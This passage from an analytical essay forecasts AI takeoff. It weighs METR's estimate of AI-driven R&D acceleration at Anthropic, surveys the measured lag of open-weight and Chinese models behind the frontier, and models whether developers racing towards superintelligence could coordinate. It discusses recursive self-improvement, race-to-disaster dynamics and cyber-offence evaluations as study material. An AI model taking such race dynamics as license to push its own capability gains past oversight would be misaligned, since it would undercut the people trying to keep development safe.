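The same update includes a simple sum for dating the AC, using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus one. If that part grows exponentially, then

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The part of the uplift due to AI has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, these would take about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

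The result depends much more on the starting point, which people disagree about, than on the target. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the starting point comes from a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the high end, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thinks the true number is a bit lower.

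| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | Spring 2027 |

If the doubling time is held at five months, the disputed starting point alone moves the date by two and a half years. The shorter doubling time in the last row also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months, but Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date. The trend would not change much if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, but it would if they have grown more enthusiastic. Kokotajlo chose five months partly to defer to colleagues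 who thought growth was slower.

The three forecasters combined this approach with others based on revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their median forecasts for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### What METR found at Anthropic

All these calculations rely on guesses about how much AI already speeds up research. The best public evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing staff and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models.

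METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models matter to this conclusion because, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace.

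A faster pace can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up training compute more quickly, but other non-AI causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, mostly from people using it as an assistant.

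The employees' estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an average of about 12 times normal productivity for staff using the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from quick Slack polls, and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A strong bottleneck would produce roughly this gap between a reported twelvefold gain and a measured twofold one, but so would exaggeration.

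There are also reasons to be careful with the twofold figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

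Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

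METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the project. METR also judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's line as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

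None of this shows whether r is above 1. While people still do part of the work, progress can speed up simply because AI takes over more of it, even if each discovery is much harder than the last. Once little human work is left to take over, r determines whether progress keeps speeding up.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which would put it within a year of the SAR. Kokotajlo, who had expected an SAR soonest among them, had previously given even odds of one before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

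METR's estimate was the largest single reason. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. The calculation is roughly that if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. They stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since research also depends on compute. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the forecast chance of such an acceleration by November was less than 4%. The project also judged in August that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. On the new measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario.

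To date the SAR, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
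| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with an acceleration of 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations mostly leave out the further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late. The last method includes this speed-up. Its date moves later if it uses only runs that also show a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, because those runs tend to have slower growth.

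The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and several depend directly on METR's estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the same arithmetic gives AI an effect of about 1.24x. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x this year, according to Zvi. If the low figure is right, the effect is within the range he expected, and much of the reason for the new forecast disappears.

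Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the model failed to predict the acceleration highly preliminary. This matters because the February 2027 date comes from the same model with inaccurate runs filtered out, which can correct a bad guess about a parameter but can't add a bottleneck that the model leaves out.

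Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the underlying trends. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark results would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, and that ordinary work at OpenAI and Google is much messier.

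Naam's evidence and METR's may both be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. An SAR also has to choose its own problems and notice when an approach is failing, so a forecast based mainly on well-specified tasks is more likely to put its arrival too early than too late. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released the same kind of detail.

### A new kind of AI

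The feedback argument assumes that AI will improve current methods. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long expected that progress might also come from a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Trends in compute and uplift would then be a poor guide to what happens next. As Astral Codex Ten notes, Davidson acknowledged that his model mostly assumes this won't happen.

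Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made a detailed version of the case in 2025. He expects superintelligence to come from a method closer to the human brain's, with a fairly simple core, rather than from large language models. Once this method does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. By his estimate, *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for a similar gap. A group of 30 people could do 30 person-years of research in a year, perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

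Byrnes's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models begin by imitating human writing, so they are useful for many things long before they can do anything better than people. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to work out its understanding from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the work would go into making it useful at all, and little would remain after that. He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by saying that people sometimes miss good ideas for years, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

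Greenblatt answered with a form of Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first. Developers will have an inefficient, partial version of the brain-like method before they have the complete one. They will probably combine it with language models, because that would make it useful sooner, and progress would then look more continuous. He also doubts that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the central ideas of modern language models, but it took years of research to get from those ideas to current systems.

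Byrnes challenged believers in a gradual takeoff to name the obstacle that would hold the new method back for long. Greenblatt answers that an early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that finding algorithms efficient enough to close that gap would take time. Meanwhile, progress would depend on how fast developers could obtain more chips. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

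They also interpret the history of the board game Go differently. Byrnes compares today's language models to the older Go programs, which played respectably until AlphaGo and its successors overtook them with a different method. Greenblatt points out that computers took many years to pass through the human range at Go. He estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best player. He adds that the comparison supports a slower takeoff than Byrnes expects, because it implies that language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes them.

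Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree partly about whether imitation would help. Greenblatt thinks developers could train a brain-like system on human data and get useful results earlier. Byrnes thinks forced imitation would get in the way of real understanding, much as a person would learn less if they automatically repeated everything they heard. Nobody has built such a system, so neither view has been tested. Greenblatt forecasts a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. The lower end of that range would still count as fast.

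## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach other developers?

Other developers tend to get abilities similar to the leading company's within months, though forecasts of a fast takeoff usually follow only the leader. The best public evidence comes from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Depending on the test, the best open-weight models of 2026 have been about two to ten months behind the best closed ones.

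Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), while the leading closed models are American. The lag between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to the lag between China and the United States. The two lags can differ because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and American companies such as Amazon release some open ones.

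### How to measure a lag

A single benchmark is a poor basis for comparison, since strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy test and almost none on a very hard one. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the statistics of school exams, and its core is a formula for the score a model should get on a given test:

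expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A test's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. If a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% and one with a capability of 160 should score 88%. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains that a single calculation estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope by finding the values that bring predicted scores closest to the real ones. The models don't all have to take the same tests.

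An open model's lag is how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That put it above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. But all these scores are uncertain by several points, so K2.6 might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

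Epoch AI allows for this by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this measure, the best open model was an average of four months behind across the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

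Over the same period, the average gap in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. It is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The often-quoted "four-month lag" is the shortest of these estimates.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged about three months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and that the gap had averaged 7 points. The later rise to four months is well within that uncertainty.

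The leader's American rivals are even closer. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over the other three equals two to four months of progress at the usual pace, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The data do not include a score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

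Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and found a lag of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

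| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months |
| Open and closed models, nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
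| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI's index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures fall within the three to nine months that *AI 2027* assumes.

### Why the figures differ

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on three sets of high-school competition problems, slightly better than Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. CAISI chose its tests in advance,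 so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models because their developers can train on the published questions or similar ones. Leading American companies do this too, but they have more paying customers and so more reason to make their models good at ordinary work. The lag in ordinary work may therefore be longer than even private tests suggest.

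The eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks could be too high for other reasons. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some closed-model developers have also had access to parts of the "private" tests, which would have helped their models reach a given score sooner. The hosting problem is less likely to affect CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

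The lag between countries is longer than the lag between open and closed models partly because the averages go back to 2023. Until mid-2024, Meta's Llama models were often the best open ones, and Chinese developers were further behind than they are today.

The lag also seems to be longer for longer tasks. In AISI's short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

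### Has the gap shrunk since early 2025?

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the case that it has. On an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, open models were nearly ten months behind when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. By June 2026 they were only 2 to 3.5 months behind.

On the 17 public and private benchmarks in the table, by contrast, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also dates the low point to R1. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that closed models led by 8 percentage points across leading benchmarks in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 and by 3.3 points in July 2026.

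Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart, but R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such models only four months earlier. The lag falls sharply in a trend that starts with V3 but holds steady or rises in one that starts with R1.

The choice of index matters too. scaling01 points out that tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Many coding tasks are easy to train on because a computer can mark them. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, suspects that the index no longer represents the true frontier, and expects open models to stay close behind in coding even if they don't elsewhere.

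Extrapolating the trends widens the disagreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But when scaling01 extended the trends in the ECI, Chinese models never caught up with American ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

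The evidence for a narrower gap is clearest in hacking, because AISI tested both periods itself and found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, the evidence seems to fit a roughly constant lag since R1 better than a steadily shrinking one.

### Kimi K3 and its successors

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind those two models.

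scaling01 estimates that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on that index. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 had caught up in some kinds of coding, but the headline was wrong about AI in general.

Kimi K3's results in hacking were further from the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 security flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that let them run any code, with an average of 20 of the flaws, while K3 never achieved it.

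The same assessment shows that a model can match a capability without matching its reliability. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached the end in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Recording only whether a model ever completed the attack would hide this gap, which would matter to a user who needs the job done or a company that wants its AI to run research for days without supervision.

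In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral released those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The programmer Simon Willison noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the top. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of the test.

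The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka avoids the problem of changing indexes by using one fixed version for every model. His results, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, put most major open models two to six months behind at release:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
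| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

The lag is shortest when an open model is released, then grows until the next one comes out. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when that model was 64 days old, but by 3 December no open model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days. By then Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro on the same index by 368 points to 337. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including these waiting periods, which is one reason its figures tend to be higher.

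Few people who download the largest models can run them. K3's files total about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. The lag is therefore longer for someone with a single computer, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for home graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

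A model behind the frontier can still be very capable. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix is publicly visible before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, one such model, had turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, and even ordinary releases come after the model already exists. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version from 24 February. Counting from February would add six weeks to any follower's lag. American companies also do more safety testing before release than Chinese ones, and scaling01 guesses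 that this could hide another month of lag.

Mythos Preview also gave reason to doubt the four-month figure. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said that a four-month lag implied a Chinese equivalent should already exist, but that it did not see one.

The explanation is probably that lag is usually measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A big jump by the leader doesn't change this number, because the follower still matches the same older model. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. This is often what people want to know, but it requires a forecast.

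By converting Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161, more than five points above Kimi K3's. Moonshot and Z.ai would reach that score in late December 2026 if each kept to its own recent trend, a lag of almost nine months. The combined trend for Chinese models gives March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that some Chinese model would score at least 160, about the level of Claude Fable 5, by March 2027.

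AISI likewise warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The figure measured how quickly open models had caught up with earlier, less abrupt progress.

### How capabilities spread

Developers behind the frontier have come close to it with far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with about a tenth of the training compute by Epoch AI's rough estimates.

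Developers can save compute by copying each other's ideas, which spread when researchers publish papers, talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. Researchers can also work out a rival's method from what the finished model does, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to put their effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models, several other labs had their own within months.

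However, companies with plenty of compute also read the papers of those with less, and can copy their open models. They also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. A follower that understood a new method perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't eliminated most of their research work.

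Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude. Researchers had used only about 4 billion tokens to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

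Distilled models tend to be weaker outside the areas their developers targeted, and smaller ones lose more. On one mathematics contest, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking. This is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives its imitators few examples to learn from, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's training data came from rivals.

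Frontier capabilities also reach other developers through open releases. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, Chinese developers told aiproem that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier, which others then improve with further training. This lets several companies keep up even if only one of them can do the most expensive part.

Theft could be faster than any of these. Someone who stole a closed model's weights, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*, would have the whole model immediately without training anything, though they would still need enough chips to run it. Public measurements of the lag might miss a theft, because the thief would have no reason to release the model.

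### What slows the spread

Chips are the main obstacle for Chinese developers. American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips, and China's own chip industry is behind. Some companies get around this by smuggling chips or renting them abroad through cloud services. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, but is much less sure after that, when China may have caught up in making chips. PodRocket cites estimates that Google has about 25% of AI compute, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%, all far more than any Chinese lab.

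Secrecy slows distillation in particular, because a rival can't train on the answers of a model it can't use. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that some US officials wanted to put the makers of Chinese models on trade blacklists. It added that the US government's unpredictable decisions about who could use Fable and Sol were pushing customers towards Chinese models.

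The supply of open models also depends on what companies choose to release. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards keeping its best ones closed. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would grow even if China's lag stayed the same.

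### Catching up and getting ahead

Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. Among the routes Epoch AI considers, a company with little compute could take the lead only by finding better methods or data first. DeepSeek, for example, has developed more efficient methods that others have adopted, and a shortage of compute may encourage researchers to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it. But testing whether an idea works at a large scale takes compute, and many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies that had plenty. Still, catching up makes it easier for a follower to take the lead later, especially if it gets more chips.

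The leader also has a growing advantage that followers can't copy from its published work. It can use its best AI for its own research months before anyone else has an equivalent, and it can run more copies. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to matter much more within a few years. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the effect may already matter.

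If the leader speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about 5 points. scaling01 put Anthropic's recent pace at 25 points a year, counting the estimated score for Mythos Preview, compared with about 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Z.ai. At Anthropic's pace, a four-month lag is a gap of more than 8 points, and a follower improving at Moonshot's pace would fall another 11 points behind each year.

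## Does a slow takeoff make coordination easier?

A slow takeoff gives companies and governments more time to reach an agreement. It also brings more developers to the frontier, and an agreement that leaves them out may not hold.

A three-year takeoff would give governments time to start with a modest agreement and extend it, whereas in a six-month takeoff they would have to recognise the danger, settle on limits and set up monitoring almost at once. Accidents with weaker systems might also persuade leaders who aren't moved by theoretical arguments.

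But warnings don't always lead to action. If each new generation of AI is profitable and mostly harmless, people may come to dismiss worries about the next one. The economy will also depend more on AI as a slow takeoff goes on, which makes stopping more expensive.

### Takeoff length and capability lag

Suppose that takeoff takes the same time for every developer, and that a follower starts one capability lag after the leader. Lags of four and eight months are both within the range that evaluators have measured.

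| Length of takeoff | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Starts 2 months before the leader finishes | Starts 2 months after the leader finishes |
| 12 months | Starts 8 months before the leader finishes | Starts 4 months before the leader finishes |
| 36 months | Starts 32 months before the leader finishes | Starts 28 months before the leader finishes |

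The leading developer finishes its takeoff before any other developer starts only if the takeoff is shorter than its lead over the next developer. A government that wanted to slow such a takeoff would have to deal with only one company, but it would have very little time. In a 36-month takeoff, even a developer two years behind starts its own takeoff a year before the leader finishes.

Followers finish first only if the leader slows down without them. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead if the pause is longer than a follower's lag. For example, if the leader pauses for six months, a follower that was four months behind ends up two months ahead, but one that was eight months behind is still two months behind.

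A follower that has started its takeoff may still be much weaker than the leader. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month progression from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, with half of the progress made in the last three months. On that path, a follower four months behind is only about two-fifths of the way when the leader finishes. Scott Alexander, in a reply to critics that Gatlen quotes, gives this kind of gap as a reason why *AI 2027* follows a single American company. Gatlen objects that the scenario keeps a Chinese rival close behind but leaves out Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though the leader's capabilities would also spread to them.

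The lag can also shrink during a slow takeoff if ideas spread freely. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compares two developers to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens if both developers keep all their discoveries secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, its lead shrinks dramatically when measured in time. Kokotajlo had earlier argued that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead through a slow takeoff, and wrote the review to correct that mistake.

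### More parties, for longer

An agreement during a slow takeoff has to include more developers and last longer. Suppose each party independently has a 90% chance of complying in any given year.

| Parties | Chance that all comply for one year | Chance that all comply for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 53% |
| 3 | 73% | 39% |
| 5 | 59% | 21% |
| 8 | 43% | 8% |

This calculation is too crude because it treats the parties' decisions as independent. If the same events led all eight parties to comply or cheat together, the chance of full compliance in a year would be 90%, as for a single party. If no two of them ever cheated in the same year, it would be only 20%. Each party's own chance of complying would also depend on what it expected the others to do.

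*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn more from better technology, but whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, and both know that they are rational, neither goes beyond a definite point. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, so adding firms doesn't necessarily make restraint harder.

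Coordination breaks down if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. The first firm to stop then falls behind before anyone follows, and racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. Distrust has a similar effect, because a firm that thinks its rival may never stop has less reason to stop itself. With low enough trust, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race showed some of the same behaviour. Their unsafe choices depended on their opponents' actions and their fear of falling behind, as well as on their appetite for risk. An agreement could therefore collapse quickly after one defection, or hold much better than the table implies if every party sees the others complying.

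A slow takeoff could help by giving firms clearer evidence of danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose risk depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and there is an equilibrium in which they hold back without government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research also favours restraint, while a delay between building an AI and revealing it makes restraint harder, because a firm can gain a secret lead. The firms in the paper know the hazard from the start, whereas real developers disagree about it. An accident during a slow takeoff might therefore change developers' behaviour, but years without one might convince them that racing is safe.

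Followers may also need a reason to stay behind. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes work without an outside enforcer, because each side gets something it would lose by cheating.

### Racing to the precipice

More developers can also make each one less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this effect. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

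score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

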